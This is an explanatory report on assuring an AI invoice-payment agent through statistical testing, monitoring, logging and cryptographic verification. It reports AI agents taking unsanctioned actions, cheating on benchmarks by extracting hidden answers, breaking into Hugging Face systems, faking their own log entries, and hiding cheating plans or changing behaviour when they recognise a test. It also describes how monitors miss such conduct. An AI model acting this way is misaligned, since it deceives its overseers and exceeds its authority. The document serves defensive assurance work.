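Even if the invoice agent meets every pass criterion in the test plan, the manufacturer will want to know how many of next year's payments could go wrong. The test results show less about that than most people expect.

### What a clean record rules out

If an agent fails at a true rate *p* and its runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

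(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs, an assurer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A 1% failure rate would still mean 100 wrong payments in every 10,000. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one payment in 10,000 goes wrong, the assurer needs about 30,000 clean runs. At 1,000 invoices a month, the manufacturer would need two and a half years to receive 30,000 invoices.

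The 1% bound is an upper limit on the failure rate. The agent may fail much less often, but 300 runs aren't enough to show that. An agent that fails once in 500 runs on average would have about a 55% chance of passing all 300. If one run fails, it takes about 474 runs, rather than 300, to show a failure rate below 1%.

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs on the same invoice may not be. Cao and colleagues found that agents' failures were concentrated on particular tasks. In the extreme case, an agent handles a given invoice the same way every time, so ten runs provide no more information than one. The table applies both assumptions, that repeats are independent and that they all give the same result, to the invoice agent's test plan.

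| Clean result | Upper bound if all runs are independent | Upper bound if repeats always agree |
|---|---|---|
| No money to a wrong account: 100 forged invoices, 10 runs each | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| No payment outside the agent's authority: 40 cases, 10 runs each | 0.7% | 7.2% |
| No improper change at another agent's request: 20 cases, 5 runs each | 3.0% | 13.9% |
| Successful shutdown: 10 separate drills | 26% | 26% |

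The correct figure probably lies between those in the two columns. An assurer with time for more runs should usually write new cases before it repeats old ones. The 3.0% also applies only to forged invoices like those in the test. If the manufacturer receives twelve such invoices a year and the agent pays 3% of them, the chance that it pays at least one in a year is about 31%.

Repeating a test helps measure an agent's consistency. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of getting through eight independent repeats without a failure (0.9⁸). A supplier that sends eight invoices a year may care more about the 43% than the 90%.

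### Ten runs out of 122

When some runs fail, the assurer can calculate a range for the true rate. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a cyber security challenge 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, or 8.2%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, has these limits:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

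Here *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 10 runs out of 122, the interval is 4.5% to 14.4%. AISI counted 19 separate actions, but some runs contained several, so dividing 19 by 122 doesn't give the share of runs that went wrong.

The bigger problem is that AISI tested seven models, and nine of the ten runs involved just one of them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Observed rate | 95% interval |
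|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The pooled rate of 8.2% is less than half the rate observed for Mythos 5 and almost three times the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also depends on how many times AISI ran each model. If each model had the same rate but an equal number of runs, the pooled rate would have been about 3.4%.

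The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is unlikely to be luck. If both had the same underlying rate of bad runs and the runs were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had at most one of their combined ten bad runs only about 2% of the time. But some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't independent, and all the intervals in the table are probably too narrow.

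The test conditions were also unusual. AISI allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. The 20.9% rate comes from one model in one test and is a poor guide to how often an invoice agent built on the same model would exceed its authority.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

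These calculations assume that the assurer can tell a failure from a success, but an automated grader makes mistakes in both directions. Let *s* be the share of failures that it catches and *f* the share of good runs that it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is *p*, the grader reports

Reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good runs. A true failure rate of 2% then appears as 6.5%. In 1,000 runs with 20 failures, the grader flags 65 runs, of which only 16 are real failures, and it misses the other four. The assurer can recover the true rate by rearranging the formula:

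p = (reported rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

With these numbers, that is 1.5% divided by 75%, or 2%.

To estimate *s* and *f*, people have to label a large sample of runs without seeing the grader's verdicts. Suppose they label 200 runs as good, and the grader wrongly flagged 10 of them. The estimate of *f* is then 5%, with a 95% interval of 2.7% to 9.0%. If *f* is 2.7%, the corrected failure rate is 4.9%. If *f* is 9.0%, the corrected rate is below zero, so the assurer can't rule out that every flag was a false alarm. Estimating *f* to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 good runs.

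Estimating *s* requires real failures, which are scarce. At a failure rate of 2%, people would have to label about 2,500 random runs to find 50 failures. The assurer could plant errors in copies of good run logs instead, but a grader may catch planted errors more easily than natural ones.

When failures are rare, it takes less work for people to read every run that the grader flags. In the example, they read 65 runs, find 16 failures and divide by 80%, the share of failures the grader catches, to estimate a total of 20. They still can't be sure how many failures the grader missed. If they also read 100 of the 935 runs it passed, they have only about a 36% chance of finding any of the four missed failures.

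The correction also assumes that the grader makes the same kinds of mistake on every agent. Once the vendor has fixed the obvious faults, the remaining faults may be subtler and *s* may fall, so the assurer needs new labels. For the invoice agent, the correction matters mainly for messages to suppliers, because the simulated bank's records show whether a payment was right.

### One model, two scores

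Even with perfect grading, a score depends on the harness, the software a tester puts around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules an agent has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same games.

With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Its best score with the Standard harness, achieved at maximum effort, was 34 points lower.

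OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on the same two features. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

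OpenAI uses these settings in its own products, so the higher score may better reflect how those products perform, though OpenAI also benefits from a harness that makes its models look good. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different developers' models on equal terms. Both scores are useful if readers know which harness produced them.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had published, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many readers didn't know that the two scores came from different harnesses. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far ahead, but the comparison exaggerated its lead.

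The invoice agent's score could be misleading in the same way. If the vendor tests the agent with a memory of every past invoice but the manufacturer's version stores only the last ten, the live agent could pay duplicates that the tested version would catch.

### Cheating and faulty tests

The scoring rules can matter as much as the harness. METR reports a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) calculated three very different figures for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

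METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimated time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

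METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI, it still judged that the model's abilities in software and research weren't far beyond those of the best competing models. That is reasonable when a test is inconclusive, as long as readers can see that the judgement rests mainly on other evidence.

A score that counts cheating as failure measures what a model achieves within the rules, while one that counts it as success is closer to what the model might achieve if nobody enforced them. Suppose the invoice agent finds the assurer's answer file in 30 of 1,000 runs and pays the right amount each time. Those payments aren't evidence that it can read an invoice, and an agent that searches files it has no reason to open may also cause trouble once deployed. The assurer should report the 30 runs separately and show the result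 with and without them.

A test can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was for some time a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, such as a hidden check for a function name that was not in the instructions.

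The 59.4% applies only to those 138 difficult problems. That is 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the full set, though there may be more among the unaudited problems. The best published score was 80.9%, so faulty problems could account for most of the remaining 19.1%.

Another fault pushed scores up. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which means it had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems OpenAI considered almost impossible. The two faults will not necessarily cancel out, because models differ in which solutions they have seen.

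OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that one also. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken, and it withdrew the recommendation. Some tasks reject correct solutions, and others have checks so weak that incomplete solutions can pass. The best score had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 percentage points of that score came from them.

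An assurer's private invoices are less likely to have been in a model's training data, but fewer people will check them for mistakes. A second clerk should therefore review the answer key, including the answers for some test cases the agent passed. If the assurer looks for mistakes only among the failures, its corrections can only raise the score.

### When a model recognises a test

Test results are also less informative if the agent behaves differently when it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and researchers measure it in three main ways.

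One way to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested is to read its written reasoning for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures count only what the models wrote, so some of the increase could come from models commenting more often on tests they already recognised.

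Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a record comes from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of both kinds and asked up to five questions about where each record came from. It measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of three developers' families.

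Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on awareness, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That holds only if the model answers honestly, which they didn't test. The choice of records also affects the score. Every model, whichever company made it, rated records of real use as less like tests when Claude models had written them.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for a signal that separates tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found one in all six open models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in each. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test. A model that never mentions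 being tested may therefore still recognise tests. The internal signal is also imperfect evidence of recognition, because the test questions differed from the real conversations in topic, style and length.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals behind such remarks in Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. A normal test would have made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

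But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Such remarks are also rare in some settings. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models made them at rates below 5% in every condition.

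These findings are compatible, because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. But an assurer usually can't tell whether a particular model behaves differently when it recognises one. Suppose the invoice agent completes 300 clean runs but recognises 240 of them as tests. If it would behave well in those 240 however it behaves in real use, only the other 60 are informative. The upper bound on its failure rate in use is then about 5% instead of 1%. If it recognises every run, more runs of the same kind don't help.

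Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give an opinion because it found that a frontier model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. METR could become more concerned if later models misbehave much less, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

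An agent's ability to recognise a test is a small threat to tests of accuracy, because an agent that misreads a smudged total will probably misread it whether or not it knows it is being tested. It is a greater threat to tests of whether the agent respects its payment limit or admits its mistakes, because the agent may do both when it recognises a test but not at work.

### Making tests harder to recognise

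The assurer can start making tests more realistic by removing clues that the accounts department is a copy, such as a supplier called Test Company 1 or a bank account with no history.

In 2025 OpenAI researchers proposed testing chatbots on real conversations by removing the original model's last reply and having the model under test write a new one. But the rest of the conversation still carries the original model's style. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine closing messages, that style still affected whether models took the conversation for a test. Agents are harder to test this way because the agent under test may do something the original agent didn't, such as make a payment, and the record then contains no response from the bank.

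More realistic tests can also be less safe. Open internet access made AISI's test more like the real world, but it also let the agents act outside the test. An assurer can't give the invoice agent a real bank account to make the test convincing, so some clues that it is a test will remain.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to switch off its recognition of tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* explains that Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This is encouraging, but they had built the difference into the model and so knew what to look for. Strong adjustments can also damage a model, and some in the work by Heidari and colleagues made one model return empty answers. The manufacturer's assurer probably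 won't have the access this method needs.

The assurer can at least measure how easily the model recognises its test, by giving the model a mixture of test logs and real logs and asking which are which. Li and colleagues recommend publishing this score beside the main results, and their software works with tests built for Inspect. If the model sorts the logs almost perfectly, the assurer should say so in its report and draw weaker conclusions from the clean runs on authority and honesty. Checks on the agent's real payments could then supply evidence that no simulated test can, but only after the agent starts handling money.

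## How is an agent checked once it is in use?

Suppose the invoice agent passes the whole test plan in January and starts paying suppliers in February. A new model version, rewritten instructions or an added tool can soon make the assurer's report out of date. The report can also go out of date even if the agent stays the same. The manufacturer may buy a competitor, and the agent may then receive invoices from 300 unfamiliar suppliers. Fraudsters may also invent a forgery that didn't exist when the assurer wrote its test cases.

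Even if each change is uncommon, together they add up quickly. Give each of these five kinds of change a 10% chance of happening in any month, independently of the others. The chance that none has happened after *m* months is

P(still current) = 0.9⁵ᵐ

That is 59% after one month, 21% after three and 0.2% after a year. On these figures, if an assurer issued a one-year certificate and made no further checks, the agent in use when it expired would almost certainly differ from the one tested.

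### Turning a change into a decision

Brundage and colleagues want a finding to lapse automatically when a key assumption behind it stops being true. Which assumptions count as key matters, because a vendor that lost its certificate every time it edited its software might put off an urgent security fix. The assurer and the manufacturer should agree beforehand how serious each change would be, and write the decision next to the validity condition. For the invoice agent, the list might look like this.

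| Validity condition | What changes | Agreed decision |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the tested model version | The developer releases a new one | Retest before it handles payments, or suspend the certificate if it is already in use |
| The instructions match the tested copy | The vendor corrects a spelling mistake | Carry on and record the change |
| The instructions match the tested copy | The vendor rewrites the rules for matching invoices to orders | Retest before using the new rules |
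| The agent has only the listed tools | The manufacturer lets it edit suppliers' bank details | Suspend until the assurer has tested the new tool |
| The payment system enforces the £5,000 limit | Somebody moves the limit into the model's instructions | Suspend at once |
| At most 5% of invoices are in foreign currencies | The share reaches 12% | Carry on with sterling invoices, send the others to staff, and test new cases |
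| The agent resists known kinds of forgery | A bank warns of a new kind | Try it on a copy of the agent within five working days, and suspend if it succeeds |

When the issuer suspends a certificate, the bank and the insurer should stop relying on the finding, but the manufacturer may keep the agent running with a clerk approving each payment. A bank that saved the report in January won't hear of a suspension in May unless somebody tells it, so the issuer should publish the current status of every certificate.

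Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automated checks for things that change quickly, such as settings, a review after each major release or serious incident, and periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance. At the manufacturer, a program could compare the live settings with the tested copy every hour. It could also run the same 50 test invoices through a copy of the agent each night, because a sudden shift in the results may reveal an unannounced model change. Once a year, the assurer could check whether the accounts staff still follow up the agent's warnings.

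### What goes into the log, and who can change it

An assurer reconstructing a payment months later needs the invoice as it arrived, the model version and instructions in force, every tool call and reply, anything the agent read from or wrote to memory, and any action by staff. Each entry needs its own timestamp. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators had to estimate the order of events because the run logs they received gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

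Some of those agents had also worked out how to fake entries in their own logs. The log would show one command while the computer ran another and returned its output. In one trial, the logged command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". METR found faked entries in about 7% of the logs. All of them looked like small experiments, although better fakes would have been harder to spot.

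The invoice agent should therefore never control the only record of its work. Its software can send each entry to a separate store, where the agent's credentials don't let it edit or delete anything. An administrator at the vendor might still be able to change entries, so someone outside the vendor should run the store. Cryptographic signatures can reveal later edits, but they can't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

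The assurer can also test whether the log is complete. METR took 100 random messages between agents and looked for the action that produced each one. It concluded that it had logs from the agents behind well over 95% of the messages, but that gaps in those logs meant it had only a little over 90% of the activity. For the invoice agent, the assurer can pick 100 random payments from the bank statements and look for the matching runs. If it finds all 100, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of payments are missing from the log.

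### Which alerts can't wait?

The payment system should automatically hold the money if the agent tries to pay an unapproved account, pay the same invoice twice or exceed £5,000, or if there is a gap in the log. A transfer can reach a fraudster within seconds, while an email to the finance team may go unread all weekend. A slow rise in the number of invoices the agent refers to staff can wait for the weekly review.

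At least two people in the finance team should be able to stop the agent at any hour without asking the vendor. The assurer should normally be able only to suspend the certificate. If it could also stop the agent, it would be deciding when the manufacturer can pay its suppliers, which would make it part of the operation it is meant to judge.

The contract could require the manufacturer to report serious incidents to the assurer within 24 hours and list minor ones monthly. But the manufacturer can't report what it hasn't noticed. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the staff running the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. A supplier may also notice that the invoice agent has paid a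 forger before the manufacturer does, so suppliers and the bank should be able to contact the assurer directly.

According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. METR (2026) grades incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and what it did to hide this. The invoice agent overreaches if it knowingly splits a £9,000 bill to get around its limit. If it then describes the halves as separate deliveries, it is also being deceptive, and the assurer should hear about it the same day, even if the supplier was owed the money.

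### How many runs should people read?

Alerts catch only the problems that somebody wrote a rule for, so people should also read some runs that set off no alert. If each run has the same independent chance *f* of being chosen and *b* runs in a month are bad, the chance of reading at least one bad run is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵇ

The table applies this to a month with 1,000 runs, of which 10 are bad.

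| Share of runs reviewed | Runs to read, on average | Chance of reading a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9.6% |
| 5% | 50 | 40% |
| 10% | 100 | 65% |
| 20% | 200 | 89% |
| 26% | 260 | 95% |

If 10 runs go wrong every month, a company that reviews 1% of its runs will take more than ten months, on average, to find its first bad one. These figures also assume that reviewers always recognise a bad run. If they miss one in five, the 89% falls to 83%.

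Picking runs individually matters. An assurer that reads every run from one working day in five also covers about 20% of runs, but if all ten bad runs happened on the same day, it has only a 20% chance of seeing any of them.

In risk-based sampling, the assurer reads more of the runs that are likely to have problems. Suppose simple rules mark 100 of the 1,000 runs as risky because they involve new bank details, a dropped connection or a bill just under £5,000, and 8 of the 10 bad runs are in this group. The assurer has time to read about 50 runs. If it picks 40 of the risky runs and 10 of the other 900, its chance of reading at least one bad run is about 98%, compared with 40% if it picked all 50 at random.

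But if all ten bad runs are among the 900 that looked ordinary, the chance drops to 11%, much lower than with random sampling. This could happen if a forger learned the rules and sent bills for £3,000 from a long-standing supplier's hacked email account. The assurer should keep its rules private, change them from time to time, and always read some runs that the rules classify as safe.

A risk-based sample also gives a misleading error rate unless the assurer corrects for how it chose the runs. If it finds three bad runs among the 40 risky ones and none among the other 10, the raw rate is 6%. At the same rate, all 100 risky runs would include about 7.5 bad ones, or 0.75% of the month's total. Even this estimate is uncertain, because ten clean runs are very weak evidence about the other 900.

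### Can software read the rest?

A program or AI model can read every run, so there is no need to guess which ones might be bad. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an online summary of METR's work with four AI companies in early 2026, says that monitors caught more than 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. The figure is second-hand, and staged misbehaviour may be easier to spot than real misbehaviour. The summary also says that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating, which is a good reason to have the software read successful runs too.

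A monitor, like the automated graders used in testing, raises false alarms. If it catches 80% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, a month with 10 bad runs among 1,000 produces about 58 alerts, of which only 8 are real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% reduces the total to about 18. Before buying a monitoring product, the manufacturer should ask for both rates and for evidence that they were measured on agents doing similar work.

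METR's investigation showed what automated reviewers can get wrong, though it didn't measure these rates. The reviewers found 96 logs with faked entries but missed several others, including one from the agent that had started the main message board. In another log, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a software project under a harmless-sounding description. The AI reviewer didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. An automated reviewer could make the same mistake with the invoice agent by treating a message from a supplier's agent as permission to change the supplier's bank details.

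The reviewers in METR's investigation could read the models' written reasoning, which often made it obvious why an agent had acted. Forlini reports that OpenAI has since begun to examine this reasoning more closely. Reading it will become less useful if models write less of it down or developers hide it from customers. For example, a reviewer who saw two payments of £4,500 to one supplier, but not the reasoning, would have to work out from the orders whether they covered two deliveries or one split bill.

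Training can also make the reasoning misleading. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. The manufacturer's assurer can measure how much a monitor depends on the reasoning by running the monitor on the same logs with and without that text. If the detection rate drops from 80% to 50% without it, the manufacturer will know how exposed it is to a change in training before the developer makes one. Such a change wouldn't affect checks against the bank's records.

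### What Australia asks of its agencies

In June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) published requirements for many of these steps in its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*. The addendum is best-practice guidance that the DTA expects agencies to apply alongside its general standard for AI. Each criterion is something that agencies either "must" or "should" do.

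| Subject | Strength | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Must | Makes a person answerable for the agent's decisions |
| Human oversight | Must | Has people approve the agent's actions or watch and intervene |
| Monitoring | Must | Continuously monitors each agent and how it interacts with its environment |
| Re-examination | Must | Tests periodically after deployment and confirms that the agent still complies |
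| Stopping | Must | Sets technical requirements for kill switches and links them to operational controls |
| Records and memory | Should | Keeps the prompts, inputs and outputs needed as records, and sets retention periods |
| Central oversight | Should | Runs a "control tower" that shows which agents are running, with their risks and costs |

The DTA suggests monitoring the order of an agent's actions, changes to its permissions, and signs that somebody has tampered with its memory. If an agent isn't allowed to delete audit logs, the agency should check that it doesn't. *Statement 38* of the DTA's general standard also requires operators to understand when, why and how to intervene, which is sensible because a kill switch doesn't help if the person on duty is afraid to use it.

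The monitoring criteria give no figures for how fast staff must respond or how many runs they should read, and they don't require an outside assurer. An agency could therefore meet them with too little monitoring to find many problems. A manufacturer that adopted the standard would have to set its own figures before an assurer could audit against it.

When an agency shuts down an agent, the DTA tells it to remove or repurpose the agent's logs, tools and other resources. Before doing so, the agency should copy whatever its record-keeping rules or an investigation might require. For example, if the agent is being retired because it paid a forger, investigators would need its logs as evidence.

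### Investigating from outside

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to look into the Hugging Face break-in. On 29 July they agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, why they did it and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI added the question of whether the test had contributed, and chose the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July.

The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 run logs. At first OpenAI gave them only about 285 logs, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised concerns about gaps, it supplied a broader set of 1,196, some of which they already had. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated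 it.

Some evidence no longer existed. On 6 July, while fixing an earlier security problem, OpenAI had replaced the system where agents were leaving messages, which erased the existing messages. METR saw only one log from before that date. The manufacturer could make the same mistake by reinstalling the agent's software after a fraud, so its incident plan should require staff to copy the records before they repair anything.

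With this material, METR could show how the agents had worked together and that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring program. It couldn't determine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement excluded those questions, along with the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned fixes. It also excluded events after 13 July, although the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that date.

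Other companies that run agents would most like to know why the alarms failed, and they have to rely on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* for an explanation. CrowdStrike, a cyber security company that OpenAI engaged as an adviser, helped to validate the report's key findings. METR didn't see the report before publication and didn't check its claims.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning. METR could say whether the cuts mattered, and it reported no important ones beyond those marked in the text. METR stands by its conclusions, but admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some decisions about wording and redactions.

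A later study shows how much a company can hold back under similar terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not an incident. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can see that evidence is missing but can't judge it.

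The manufacturer can settle the terms of an investigation before it buys the agent, when it negotiates the assurer's access. Its contract with the vendor could let the insurer appoint the investigator, require the vendor to preserve its logs, and allow the investigator to examine the failure of any safeguard.

### What monitoring costs

Storage is the smallest expense. If a run log with its invoice takes up two megabytes, 1,000 runs a month produce 24 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a phone. Reading the logs costs far more. A person who spends ten minutes on each log needs just over eight hours a month to read 50 and about 33 hours to read 200. Software is cheaper for short logs, but METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits in its investigation. That is about $300 per run log, although the credits also covered experiments and analysis of the agents' messages.

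Full logs also put privacy at risk, because they contain suppliers' bank details and staff emails, which the agent may repeat in its reasoning. The DTA wants agencies to make sure explanations drawn from this reasoning don't expose personal data. The manufacturer could mask account numbers in the copies that reviewers read and restrict access to the originals. Deleting logs early would protect privacy better, but they may still be needed to investigate a duplicate payment that is discovered only when a supplier closes its books at the end of the year.

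Alert fatigue can make a good monitor useless. In the example with 58 alerts and 8 bad runs, about six in seven alerts are false alarms, and staff may start dismissing alerts without looking. The manufacturer could probably cope with 58 a month, but a company with 50,000 runs and the same rates would get about 2,900. It would do better to interrupt staff only for alerts from fixed rules that are rarely wrong, such as a rule against payments to unapproved accounts, and to put the runs the AI monitor flags in a queue with the riskiest first.

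An assurer that runs the monitoring itself sees problems early and doesn't have to rely on records the vendor has selected. But if its monitor misses a fraud, it has to criticise its own work in its next report. It also earns a monthly fee that it could lose by suspending the certificate. It is safer for the manufacturer or a separate firm to run the monitor while the assurer keeps its own read-only access to the logs.

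The assurer can then test the monitor by planting bad runs without warning the people who operate it. If the monitor catches 16 of 20, the observed detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 58% to 92%. The planted runs should go through a test account so that the test doesn't send real money to a forger.

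## What can be proved about an agent rather than tested?

The invoice agent may still do something new tomorrow, however many runs an assurer tests or reads. For a few claims, a proof can give stronger assurance than a sample of runs, provided its assumptions hold. The bank can verify who the agent is and who authorised it to pay. An assurer can verify which software is running and whether anyone has altered the record of what the agent did. A programmer can prove that certain payments will never leave the account, whatever the model outputs.

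### Who is the agent, and who authorised it?

A signed credential is a digitally signed statement about an agent. The signer signs it with a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If somebody later changes a figure in the statement from £5,000 to £50,000, the check fails.

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of such credentials for AI agents. A controller sets up the agent's identity, an issuer vouches for facts about it, the agent holds the credentials, and a verifier decides whether to deal with it. For the invoice agent, the manufacturer would be the controller. The manufacturer's finance department could issue a credential that lets the agent pay up to £5,000, and the bank would be the verifier.

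The manufacturer creates two pairs of keys. It keeps one pair for administration and gives the agent the other for daily signing, so an attacker who breaks into the agent can't take over its whole identity. It then publishes an identifier and both public keys on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls. The agent sends a signed request for the credential to the finance department, which checks the request and signs the credential.

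When the agent wants to make a payment, the bank sends it a new random number. The agent returns the credential and the number, and signs the whole reply. The bank looks up the agent's public key and checks the signature. It also checks that the number is the one it just sent, because a fraudster could resend an old reply. It then confirms that it trusts the issuer, that the credential belongs to this agent and that it hasn't expired. Xu and colleagues tried their system on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain and report delays of seconds and fees below one dollar.

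For payments, the bank should check whether the issuer has withdrawn the credential, as well as whether it has expired. Otherwise, if the manufacturer cuts the limit to £1,000 in May, a credential valid until December would still pass the bank's checks.

A valid signature proves who made a claim about an agent, but the claim may still be false. If a vendor obtains a credential stating that its agent detects 99% of forged invoices, the signature is valid even if the issuer tested the agent carelessly. Xu and colleagues assume that issuers do their job correctly. They want issuers to try out each tool an agent claims to have and run standard benchmarks before signing, but the results can go out of date.

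They therefore add a check at the time of the interaction. The verifier sets a small task with a deadline, such as summarising a text and looking up the date with a named tool. They argue that an agent can't fake its readiness, but they define readiness by what the verifier can observe from outside, so an agent could pass by forwarding the task to a better agent and signing the answer. The check is still useful for finding an agent that is offline or has lost a tool.

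### What software is running?

The bank now knows which key signed the payment request, but the vendor may have changed the software that uses the key. Hardware attestation can reveal such a change. The maker of a computer chip puts a private key inside it and vouches for the matching public key. When the computer loads the agent's software, the chip calculates a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes. The assurer sends a new random number, and the chip signs the number and the hash together. The assurer checks the signature, then compares the hash with the hash of the version it tested.

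The hashes will differ if the vendor has rewritten the rules for matching invoices and the chip included those rules in its calculation. The chip may miss a settings file that the software loads later, or an attacker's changes to a program that is already running. The assurer also has to trust the chip's design, its maker, and anyone with physical access to the machine. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a research plan from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes secure hardware as practical today but less secure than purely cryptographic methods.

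The invoice agent has a bigger gap because the vendor rents the model. An attestation from the vendor's server covers the software that calls the model, but the model runs on the model developer's computers. Unless those computers also produce attestations, the assurer can't tell whether the developer has replaced the model.

### Has anyone changed the log?

A hash chain makes changes to a run log detectable. Each time the software writes an entry, it calculates a hash from that entry and the previous hash:

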